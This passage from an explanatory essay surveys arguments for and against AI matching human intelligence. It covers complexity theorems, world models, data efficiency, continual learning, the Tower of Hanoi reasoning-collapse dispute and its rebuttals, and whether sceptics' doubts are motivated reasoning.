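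Defenders of the argument could instead say that text is only a small part of human behaviour, or that models will fall back towards chance as situations become more complicated. The second claim would be a proper prediction, though so far a longer passage has usually made the next piece of text easier to predict. They could also correctly point out that one system of limited size can't refute a theorem about growth, but for the same reason the theorem can't show that any particular system of limited size is impossible.

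A child comes to behave much like other people within about twenty years, largely by watching and listening to them. If the mind is a computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child's learning is presumably one too, and Ingenia may use any method, including the child's. They do distinguish running the computation that makes up a mind from finding that computation, and say that the theorem would hold even if all human thinking were tractable. This distinction explains how adults can think quickly, but not how children learn.

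Their best reply would probably be that evolution has already prepared a child's brain for learning, and that finding such a starting point is the intractable part. This could be right, but the theorem doesn't establish it. Developers can also build useful starting points into their networks, as they did with convolution for images.

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) added an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, and an ordinary physical process produced us, then either NP-hard problems have fast solutions or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumption that NP-hard problems lack fast solutions than to believe that something so unlikely happened.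 But these may not be the only options. Intractability is about how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and evolution had to solve the problem at only one size, with an enormous number of animals and hundreds of millions of years to do it in.

### What a theorem about real systems would need

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. To prove that learning human behaviour is infeasible, someone would first have to define it mathematically, and no one has a definition precise enough to start from. The proof would then have to show that a method able to learn this particular distribution of behaviour could also solve a problem known to be hard.

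To show that learning human-like thought is infeasible, it might be enough to find some part of human behaviour that no machine could learn. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, and some algorithms scramble their input. For example, someone could encrypt messages with a one-time pad, which shifts each letter by a secret random number. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted text without the pad, but neither could another person, so this wouldn't show that machines fall short of humans. Learning might also become much easier if the training data included the algorithm's intermediate steps or computer code for it. Guerzhoy therefore thinks that a proof of this kind would also have to show that the unlearnable part is interesting in itself.

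A proof would probably also have to deal with *inductive biases*, the tendencies that make a learning method find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. No bias helps with every possible dataset, but the right one can make a particular dataset much easier to learn. Perhaps nobody will ever find a good bias for human behaviour as a whole, but no one has proved that.

Engineers would also need to know how many steps a problem takes at the size they care about, and they can't infer this from the fact that the problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that takes 1.01ⁿ steps is exponential, yet it needs only about 21,000 steps when n is 1,000. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as tractable, but it needs 10³⁰ steps at the same size.

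Even with all this, the theorem would cover only one way of building AI. Ingenia has to use examples of human behavior to produce a program that behaves as people do. The theorem wouldn't apply to a machine that does the same work without imitating people, such as one that learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning.

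## The view that today's systems lack something essential

Many sceptics think that people can build a human-level machine and probably will, but that bigger versions of today's systems won't be enough, because these systems lack something that human intelligence depends on. Some say the missing ability is understanding the physical world, and others say it is learning from a few examples, continuing to learn on the job, or reasoning reliably.

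### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs because he considers large language models a dead end. He expects these models to become even more useful for writing code. But he told Wired that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

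LeCun's reason is that text is unusually easy to predict, because only a limited number of pieces can come next. Nobody can list all the ways the next second of a video might look, and most of the differences, such as how each leaf on a tree moves, don't matter. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of what happens in the world is much harder to predict. He added that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, but nobody has built a car that drives itself anywhere in any conditions, or a robot that can do a task without being trained for it.

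AMI Labs wants to build *world models* instead. Such a system would work roughly like this:

1. One network turns what the cameras show into a short description that leaves out unpredictable detail.
2. Another network takes this description and a possible action, and predicts the description of what would follow.
3. The system tries out many series of actions in this way, and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

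If a robot's arm is about to push a cup off a table, the model should predict that the cup will fall and probably break, but not where each piece will land.

The driving example is weaker than it looks, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years seeing and moving. LeCun would agree, since he thinks people build their world model in those years. A language model might acquire one too, because predicting text well already takes some knowledge of how objects behave, and developers now also train models on images and video. So far LeCun has better evidence that something is missing than that his company, AMI Labs, can supply it. The company had announced $1.03 billion of funding by March 2026, before it had any product, according to Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*, and LeCun gave no date for the first world model.

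### Bodily skill

LeCun often says that AI lacks the common sense of a cat, which can cross a cluttered room and judge a mouse's jump without learning from text. Hans Moravec similarly observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. People now call this *Moravec's paradox*.

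Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving are harder to build into machines than abstract reasoning. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so we do both well without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because we are bad at it. A machine may need much less computation to reason well than to see or move well.

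Robots also lack the kind of training data that made language models possible. People have put trillions of words online, but there is no comparable record of how their fingers move when they tie their shoes. A robot can collect its own data, but only in real time, and it breaks things in the process. Simulated practice is faster but reproduces touch and friction imperfectly.

Driverless taxis are the best counterexample so far. They carry paying passengers in several cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen, and remote staff can help a car that gets stuck. They succeed at a physical job, though they still fall well short of a person, who can rent a car in a foreign country and drive it there.

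Whether machines' lack of physical skill matters depends on the definition of AGI. Someone who is completely paralysed can be an excellent mathematician, so a machine could match people at intellectual work without any physical skill. OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, is harder to meet without robots if physical jobs count. LeCun's deeper worry is that thinking depends on understanding the physical world. Since 2025, models have become very good at mathematics without learning physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher, which counts against a strong version of this view.

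### Learning from little data

A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words by the early teens. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a language model it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the child takes in. The leading American companies don't publish how much text they train their newest models on.

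Words are not all that a child takes in, as LeCun likes to point out. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours:

2 × 10⁶ bytes/s × 16,000 hours × 3,600 s/hour ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Qwen3's training text comes to about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, if each token is four characters long, which is nearly equal to the amount of data a young child takes in through sight. LeCun concludes that developers should train machines on video. But children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason, so most of that visual data can't be essential, and it is still unclear how children learn from so few words.

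Another reply is that the comparison is unfair because a network starts from random weights, while evolution has prepared a baby's brain. This probably explains part of the difference. But the genome is far too small to store the information in trillions of words, so evolution must mostly have given us a better way of learning, as Sutskever also thinks.

A developer could also argue that efficiency doesn't matter if the data exist. That is a good answer for mathematics or programming, where a model can practise on an almost unlimited number of problems that software can check, but a poor one for a rare disease with forty known patients. Models have also become better at picking up a new task from a few examples within one session, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 show how far this can go. As of late 2026, the gap is therefore much clearer in training than in what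 trained models can do with a small amount of new information.

### Learning on the job

Models usually don't retain what they pick up in a session. Nick Bostrom thinks current AI lacks *continual learning*, which is lasting improvement from experience after a system is put to use. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, in 2026 he compared using these systems to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

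Dwarkesh Patel gave a fuller version of this complaint in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He asks us to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students. At each student's first mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody would learn the saxophone like this, however good the notes, but people have to train a language model for a job in much the same way. Patel thinks human workers are valuable mainly because they build up context and learn from their own failures, and less because of their raw intelligence.

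Richard Sutton goes further, telling Patel that a language model in use makes no lasting adjustment when something unexpected happens, whereas animals constantly learn from surprises. He wants systems that learn continually and need no separate training phase.

Developers could in principle keep adjusting a model's weights while people use it, but training on new material tends to overwrite what a network learned before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Most jobs also don't provide a clear score to train on. A program either passes its checks or doesn't, but an assistant who writes a tactless email may get no feedback for months, and even then it may be vague. A model that learned from every customer could also reveal one customer's secrets to another.

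So far developers have mostly worked around the gap by giving agents notes, searchable records and longer sessions. This helps a great deal with knowledge that people can write down, such as which supplier always delivers late, and much office work relies on such knowledge. It helps less with skills that nobody can put into words, which is the point of Patel's saxophone example. Developers also release new models trained on later data every few months, so models do learn in a sense, but slowly and in the same way for every user.

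### Reliable reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has said for decades that neural networks fail on problems too different from their training data. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he called large language models "deeply flawed imitators". He gave examples of systems that couldn't label the parts of an elephant or drew wiring diagrams that might kill someone. He doubts that more data and computation will fix this, because he sees scaling laws as observed trends that can stop holding.

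Marcus thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways, while a language model only predicts sequences. He would combine neural networks with systems that handle explicit symbols and rules, as ordinary software does. Sutton sent him a message praising his long fight to point out the limits of language models. But the two would address these limits in nearly opposite ways, because Sutton, in his "bitter lesson", warns against building human ideas about the mind into machines.

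Even OpenAI's Greg Brockman calls the technology "very jagged", meaning it is superhuman at some tasks and bad at others that anyone can do. The latest systems still fail a fair number of puzzles that people wrote for other people. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 74.8% of a set of 255.

LeCun argues that language models are bound to be unreliable because small errors add up. If each piece of text has a chance *e* of being wrong and nothing corrects a mistake, an answer of *n* pieces has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of containing no mistakes. With one error in a thousand pieces, an answer of 10,000 pieces would contain no mistakes less than once in 20,000 tries. The formula is correct under that assumption, but models that write out their working often correct their errors, and most slips in a long text don't spoil the answer. The argument is much stronger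 for tasks in which every step has to be right.

### Apple's puzzles

Tasks of that kind caused the best-known dispute about machine reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave language models four puzzles that the researchers, who worked at Apple, could make larger one step at a time:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of *n* disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
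- **Checker Jumping:** Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row that has one empty space, by sliding and jumping forwards only. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

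They chose puzzles partly to avoid *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. They mainly compared *reasoning models*, which write out their working at length before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. A program checked every move.

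The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models were ahead on medium ones. Neither kind solved any of the large ones. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, they mostly failed with only three pairs, although the solution takes 11 moves.

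Two other results seemed even more telling. As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote out more reasoning, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, though they were well below their length limit. And when Shojaee and colleagues included the method for solving the tower in the question, so that the models only had to follow it, they still collapsed at about the same size. The researchers suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

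Marcus wrote about the experiment in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He noted that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957 and that first-year AI students routinely do the same. He conceded that many people make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that this is why we invented computers.

### What the critics found

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. The most damaging objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues used such a boat, so they marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles.

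Lawsen also argued that models fail on tall towers because the answers are too long. At about ten pieces of text per move, a limit of 64,000 pieces leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen accepts that this doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks, but some models also stopped early and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. In a few preliminary trials, Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. Finally, the Blocks World question required the *smallest* number of moves, which is NP-hard to find, though the checking program would have accepted any valid solution.

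Shojaee and colleagues answered these objections in a later version of their paper. They dropped the impossible crossings and noted that the models had mostly failed with three or more pairs. They also showed that models go wrong long before they reach the limit on output length. With ten disks, the first illegal move usually came within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves, and with eight disks, around move 40 of 255. They barred models from writing programs because they wanted to test reasoning, just as a teacher may forbid software in a calculus exam.

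Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results partly supported each side. They asked for only a few moves of the tower at a time, to rule out length as the problem, and the model still struggled from about eight disks. But it reliably took 100 pairs across the river in a boat for four, though the large number adds little difficulty, because a simple pattern works for any number of pairs: two pairs cross and one comes back. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, puzzles that have very few solutions.

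### Why performance collapses suddenly

Small, steady errors may be enough to explain a sudden collapse, even if the model understands the method. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight, and about once in 29,000 attempts with ten.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers asked models for the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised answer wouldn't help. Accuracy fell with length roughly as their formula for accumulating errors predicted. But the explanation may be incomplete. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude's first mistake came before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten, whereas a constant error rate would put it at about the same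 move in both.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested later models on nine kinds of puzzle and again found sharp collapses in accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro generally collapsed at higher complexity than the others, and GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of its puzzles. The researchers assume that a model that really reasons would get worse gradually, so they take a sudden collapse as evidence of pattern matching. But their paper also gives the formula for accumulating errors, which predicts a sudden collapse for anyone who makes occasional slips, including a person who understands the puzzle perfectly.

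If small errors are the problem, engineers can correct them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system splits the task into single moves and has language models vote on each one. For example, if each vote is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of nine votes is wrong only about once in 80 million moves, so the chance of getting through a million moves without an error is about 99%.

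### How newer models do

Letting a model write and run programs also helps. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models work out a hidden logical formula one term at a time. To find the next term, a model has to cancel out the effect of all the earlier ones, so the work grows with each term. With 15 terms already known, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the next one in 10 out of 10 cases. With 127 known, it succeeded in 3 out of 100 cases, but when it could run code, it succeeded in 50 out of 50. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern.

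The unaided models are also improving quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that three leading language models, tested in April 2026, solved none of its 200 very hard Sudoku puzzles. In October the researchers gave newer models 50 puzzles each. GPT-6 Astra solved 68% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54%. Both also solved all of a set of hard Snowflake puzzles, another type on which the April models had scored zero, but only 26% of a set of hard mazes. In many of the Sudoku failures, the run hit a length limit or a technical error before the model gave any answer.

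Apple's experiment found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, and a milder form of it remains. The Sudoku results make it unlikely that the collapse is a fixed limit. The work with code also matters for whether machines can match human intelligence. Shojaee and colleagues were entitled to forbid tools in their test, but a machine that solves a problem by writing a program has still solved it, just as an accountant who uses a spreadsheet is still doing the job.

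### Fundamental gaps or ordinary engineering?

Brockman treats the remaining weaknesses as ordinary engineering problems. He describes a colleague who couldn't get OpenAI's models to do difficult low-level programming until a new version built the whole thing from his design document. Marcus replies that people have been telling him for 25 years that a little more data will solve the problem next year.

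*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) gives a philosophical reason to think the gaps are fundamental. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics. One is that words must be connected to the things they stand for. An anthropologist would say that we form concepts by handling things, and a lawyer would say that someone whose words have no link to a shared world can't be a witness. Bakshi argues that none of these requirements reduces to another, so no single advance in design, and no amount of scaling alone, can meet them all.

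The conclusion doesn't follow, because one process can produce a set of abilities that we may need separate sciences to describe. For example, natural selection produced humans, who have both hands and markets, even though nobody can reduce economics to anatomy. People have to experiment to find out whether one training method can produce several abilities at once.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as "present methods". GPT-4 in 2023 didn't write out long working before it answered, and the agents of 2026 do that, run code and keep notes. Someone who said in 2023 that pure text prediction would never be enough may have been right, even if systems built around text prediction turn out to be. It helps to say in advance what would close each gap, and reasonable tests might look like this:

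| Missing ability | What would count as closing the gap |
|---|---|
| A model of the physical world | Predicting the results of actions in unfamiliar real scenes as well as an adult does |
| Bodily skill | A robot that does housework in homes it has never seen, with no more instruction than a new cleaner gets |
| Learning from little data | A model that has had no more words and pictures than a twelve-year-old, and does as well as one on new school tests |
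| Continual learning | An agent that improves over six months in a job as much as a new employee does, without its developers retraining it |
| Reliable reasoning | On long tasks of an unfamiliar kind, no more errors than a careful person with the same tools |

A machine could fail some of these tests and still match people at intellectual work. It wouldn't need to learn as efficiently as a child if it could get more data, and it wouldn't need a cleaner's dexterity if the work was at a desk. But it would probably need reliable reasoning, because one unnoticed mistake can ruin weeks of work, and some way to keep what it learns, because most skilled jobs take months to learn.

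## Whether sceptics are unwilling to believe it

Other people can test sceptics' claims that machines can't reason reliably or learn on the job. But some who believe in machine intelligence suspect that the sceptics' real reason for doubt is that they don't want machines to match us. They are accusing the sceptics of *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. The motive they usually suspect is *human exceptionalism*, the conviction that human minds have a standing or capacity that nothing else can share.

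### Heads in the sand

In 1950, Turing accused sceptics of being unwilling to believe that machines could think. One of the nine objections he discussed, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that thinking machines would be "too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the question, because we like to believe that we are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do. In a radio broadcast the following year, he added that intellectuals would also be afraid of losing their jobs.

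Turing thought this objection didn't need refuting, and suggested that the people who held it seek consolation in the transmigration of souls.

Turing had a kinder explanation for why some people grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever fall in love, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. In his view, most people have seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow job and useless for anything slightly different. They conclude that all machines must be like that, much as an English child may decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. On this account, they are generalising from too few cases rather than protecting their pride, so better machines should change their minds.

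### The AI effect

Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine could do one of these things seldom helps, because people then think the method "rather base". In *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, Pamela McCorduck wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. People now call this the *AI effect*, in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

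Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, gives the board game Go as an example. Before 2016, computer scientists expected to wait at least another decade for a program that could beat the best players, and people said the game required something like artistic intuition. Then AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. By 2023, the critic James Bridle was grouping Go with chess as a narrow kind of puzzle, in contrast to imagination and creativity. Another critic, Kate Crawford, attributed the program's surprising moves to "statistical analysis at scale". Krašovec replies that Lee's brain was only firing neurons, but nobody takes that as proof that he played without intelligence.

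Krašovec attributes this scepticism to how we experience our own intelligence, rather than to wounded pride. We experience it as awareness, so we find it hard to imagine one without the other. When a machine behaves intelligently, we feel that it must be aware, but we are also sure that it isn't, and the easiest way to resolve the conflict is to deny that it is intelligent. This fits some critics well. Meredith Broussard, for example, wrote that AlphaGo isn't intelligent because it has no consciousness. But Krašovec offers no test of the explanation. If it is right, these critics are confusing intelligence with awareness rather than refusing to face a fact.

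The Go example also doesn't show that any one person changed their standard. Suppose ten critics each name a different task as the true mark of intelligence, and machines master one of the tasks each year. Each time, the critic who named that task concedes and stops objecting, while the others continue. To an outsider, the sceptics' demands would seem to keep changing, even though each critic had been consistent.

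Even a critic who does change standards may have a good reason. A teacher who assumes that anyone who can sing beautifully in Italian can also speak it should drop that test after meeting an opera singer who learned every word by ear. Similarly, many people treated chess as a test of general intelligence until a machine that could only play chess beat the world champion.

### Four reasons for reluctance

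Critics of the sceptics don't all think that reluctance is irrational. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, their 2023 essay, gave four reasons why people hesitated to say that the language models of the time were AGI:

1. healthy scepticism about the tests
2. commitment to a rival theory of how to build AI
3. devotion to human, or biological, exceptionalism
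4. worry about what AGI would do to the economy.

They think the first reason is often a good one. A person who passes a well-made law exam can usually do a range of related legal work too, but a model may pass because its developers trained it narrowly on that type of question. People also tend to assume that anyone who writes fluently is intelligent. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the hero of *Being There*, whom everyone takes seriously because he looks like someone they should take seriously.

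For the second reason, they name the linguist Noam Chomsky and Gary Marcus, who both think that neural networks trained on text lack something essential. They usefully distinguish *prescriptive* criticism, which demands that an intelligent machine be built in a certain way, whatever it can do, from *empirical* criticism, which predicts that a certain way of building machines won't work. A machine built that way refutes the empirical criticism if it passes a well-made test. They reject prescriptive criticism because they think passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, people should amend the test. So they too accept that people may change a standard after a machine has met it.

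The fourth reason is that some sceptics confuse what is true with what would be good. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspect that people who call AI "neither artificial nor intelligent" are often expressing economic insecurity. They suggest that Americans would have welcomed AGI more warmly in the 1950s, when most people shared in the gains from new technology.

Their case for the third reason, exceptionalism, is the weakest. They name nobody who is sceptical because of it, and say only that sceptics "unmoved by metrics" may be unwilling to accept any evidence. But distrust of the metrics was their own first reason, and they called it healthy. Someone might ignore a model's exam results to defend the human spirit, or because they know how the developers trained it.

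### Copernicus and Darwin

People who attribute scepticism to human exceptionalism often appeal to history. Mikhail Belkin is one of four academics at the University of California San Diego who argued in *Nature* that today's language models are already AGI. In a university article by Erika Johnson, he says the subject is emotionally charged because it challenges the idea that we are uniquely intelligent. He says Copernicus moved us from the centre of the universe, Darwin took away our privileged place in nature, and now we may have to accept other kinds of minds.

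In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* (2024), the philosopher Benjamin Bratton calls AI a new "Copernican Trauma". The comparison goes back to Sigmund Freud, who counted psychoanalysis as the third such blow, after Copernicus's and Darwin's, because it showed that we don't fully know our own minds. Bratton sorts people's reactions to AI into denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. He says this is only a typology, not a diagnosis, and that some denial has been useful. Researchers moved from hand-written rules to neural networks partly because critics kept refuting the claims made for the older methods.

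Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, call AI the "fourth decentering revolution". They describe two defensive reactions to it, insisting that AI is a mere tool and imagining it as a rival super-agent. They think both are attempts to preserve the image of humans as the unchallenged centre. This theory is very hard to test, because they could explain almost any disagreement as a defence, whether the other person dismisses AI or fears it.

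Some of Copernicus's opponents relied on scripture, as Turing recalled, but astronomers also had a good scientific objection, so the history is less one-sided than the comparison suggests. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year, and nobody measured such a shift until 1838. The astronomers' doubt was reasonable but mistaken, because the stars were much further away than most of them had supposed.

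The comparison also leaves out the challenges to human uniqueness that failed. In the early 1900s a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to tiny movements his questioners made unknowingly, and that he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Anyone who had doubted Hans out of human vanity would have been right. We remember Copernicus and Darwin because they were right, so we can't use them to estimate how often such challenges succeed.

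### "AI denialism" and its critics

The accusation became much more pointed in 2025. Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, criticised pundits who said that progress had stalled, that AI was a financial bubble and that its output was "slop". He argued in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* that talk of a bubble is a defence mechanism, and that society had entered denial, the first stage of grief, because humans may soon lose their "cognitive supremacy". Rosenberg doesn't welcome that loss. He says he has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade and that AI is getting too smart too fast.

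He cites a survey in which 85% of organisations had increased their spending on AI in 2025, and another in which 20% already got tangible value from it. But heavy investment can't rule out a bubble, since every bubble has it, and a sceptic could ask about the other 80%. Models improved a great deal in 2026, so we can reject the pundits' claim that progress had stalled without appealing to the psychology of grief.

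The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, describes three forms of denial in the press. Some writers say that AI is incompetent, some that it is only a "stochastic parrot" that recombines words without understanding them, and some that it won't affect the economy much. Mounk replies to the second group that a machine which does weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world however it works inside. That is a good reply about the consequences of AI, but it leaves open whether the machine understands anything.

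Mounk's third group seems to be in a different position from the first. He grants that mass disruption of office work and the promised gains in productivity hadn't yet appeared when he wrote, but he expects them later because organisations take time to adapt. Someone who expects these effects to stay small is disagreeing with his forecast, not denying a fact. People can also neglect a subject without doubting its importance. Mounk admits that he finds it hard to act on his conviction that AI matters enormously, and that most articles in his own magazine don't touch on it.

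In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, the computational linguist Emily Bender (2026) replies to a similar essay that Rosenberg wrote for Big Think. She says that the label "denialism" portrays opponents of AI as frightened, ill-informed or wishful, and so dismisses them without a hearing. She says they are actively fighting a project they object to, including its data centres, its use of artists' work and its effect on jobs. She also rejects the premises that "AI" names a single real thing and that it is inevitable, and points out that its promoters have the money to buy politicians' attention.

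She is right that people can resist the machines without denying their abilities, just as someone can campaign against a dam without doubting that it will hold water. But her reply doesn't settle what the machines can do, and when the business professor Ethan Mollick asked critics to design the hardest possible tests, she answered that it isn't her job to test products for technology companies. That is a fair position for a campaigner, but it leaves others less able to tell what evidence would change her mind about the machines' abilities.

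In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens makes a more logical complaint. He distinguishes *denial*, a common way of coping with bad news, from *denialism*, the rejection of established facts despite overwhelming proof. He says Rosenberg moves from one to the other without naming anyone who does either. Saying that nobody uses language models would be denialism, but most critics make narrower, checkable claims. Calling these critics denialists prejudices readers before they hear the argument, which logicians call *poisoning the well*.

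Mind Matters asks its readers for donations in light of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and it belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. It therefore has the motive Rosenberg describes. But Stevens's distinction is sound, and Rosenberg's essay names no opponents, regardless of who points this out.

### What a motive can tell you

People's reasons for wanting a conclusion to be true don't affect whether their argument for it is sound. J.R. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem has a problem at the step where a person must know that a system is consistent, and it would have the same problem if Lucas had wanted machines to think. Michael Guerzhoy likewise found the gap in the infeasibility theorem by reading the proof, without needing to know why anyone had wanted to prove it.

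The writer C.S. Lewis invented the name "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are. A patient who hopes that a lump is harmless may be right. We need a special explanation for the patient's belief only if we already know it's false or that the patient has no good grounds for it.

Motives matter more when someone offers only an opinion, because then you have to decide how far to trust it. Suppose you think it equally likely that machines will or won't match people within ten years, and you ask two experts:

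- An impartial expert gives the correct answer 80% of the time, whichever it is.
- A reluctant expert who would hate it to happen says "no" 95% of the time when "no" is correct, and still says "no" 80% of the time when "yes" is correct.

If the impartial expert says "no", your confidence in that answer should rise from 50% to 80%. If the reluctant expert says it, your confidence should rise only to

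0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

because you would probably have heard "no" in any case. But if the reluctant expert says "yes", your confidence in "yes" should rise to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%

which is as much as if the impartial expert had said it. A motive makes the opinion it favours nearly worthless as evidence, but leaves the opposite opinion at full strength. That is why it means something when Greg Brockman, whose company sells language models, calls them "very jagged".

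An author's motives can affect an argument, because authors choose which evidence to include. A critic could list twenty real failures and leave out two thousand successes, and a company could do the reverse. You can check every item on such a list and still come away with a false impression, so knowing the author's motive is a good reason to look for missing evidence.

### Telling motivated doubt from reasoned doubt

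One can't see a motive directly, but motivated and reasoned people should behave differently when new evidence arrives. The same checks work for sceptics and believers:

| What to check | A bad sign in a sceptic | A bad sign in a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Won't say what a machine would have to do to change their mind | Won't say what failure would change theirs |
| Changes of standard | Finds fault with a test only after a machine passes it | Finds fault with a test only after a machine fails it |
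| Equal treatment | Demands perfection from machines but not from people | Excuses mistakes that would cost a person their job |
| Contact with the evidence | Judges systems without having tried them | Relies on demonstrations chosen by the seller |

Predictions are probably the best evidence, because nobody can adjust them afterwards. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith predicted that machines would fail on tests with constantly renewed material. That prediction could be proved wrong, and someone who only wanted to protect a belief would be wiser to stay vague. We can learn more from how they respond when results go against them. They might accept the result, or explain what was wrong with the test and propose a better one before anyone has tried it. If they only explain results away, their doubt starts to look like unwillingness to believe.

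Bratton describes an extreme case that Agüera y Arcas calls the "Marcus Loop", after Gary Marcus. A critic says something is impossible. When it happens, the critic says it doesn't really count, then that it will soon fail, and finally, when millions of people are using it, that it is bad for society. This would be a clear case of moving standards, but Bratton doesn't quote Marcus at any of the steps. The last step isn't necessarily an evasion either, because someone can consistently think that a technology is unreliable and that its wide use does harm, just as a useless medicine can have dangerous side effects.

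Belkin and the other San Diego academics make a good point about judging machines and people by the same standard. Johnson reports that they complain that people demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries before calling a machine intelligent, though hardly any human could meet that standard. They also compare the false statements of language models with people's false memories. But demanding revolutionary discoveries is reasonable if the question is whether machines can replace all of human science, since humanity as a whole does make them.

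Mounk's best example is an essay for *The New Yorker* in which Jia Tolentino called AI "frankly gross" and said that she had never used ChatGPT. Without having used the program, she would have a poor basis for judging what it can do, though she can still reasonably express distaste for it.

None of these signs is conclusive. A forecaster who always errs in the same direction might have a bad theory and no emotional stake. People also find it hard to drop a theory they have worked on for thirty years, even if they don't care about human uniqueness.

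### The believers' motives

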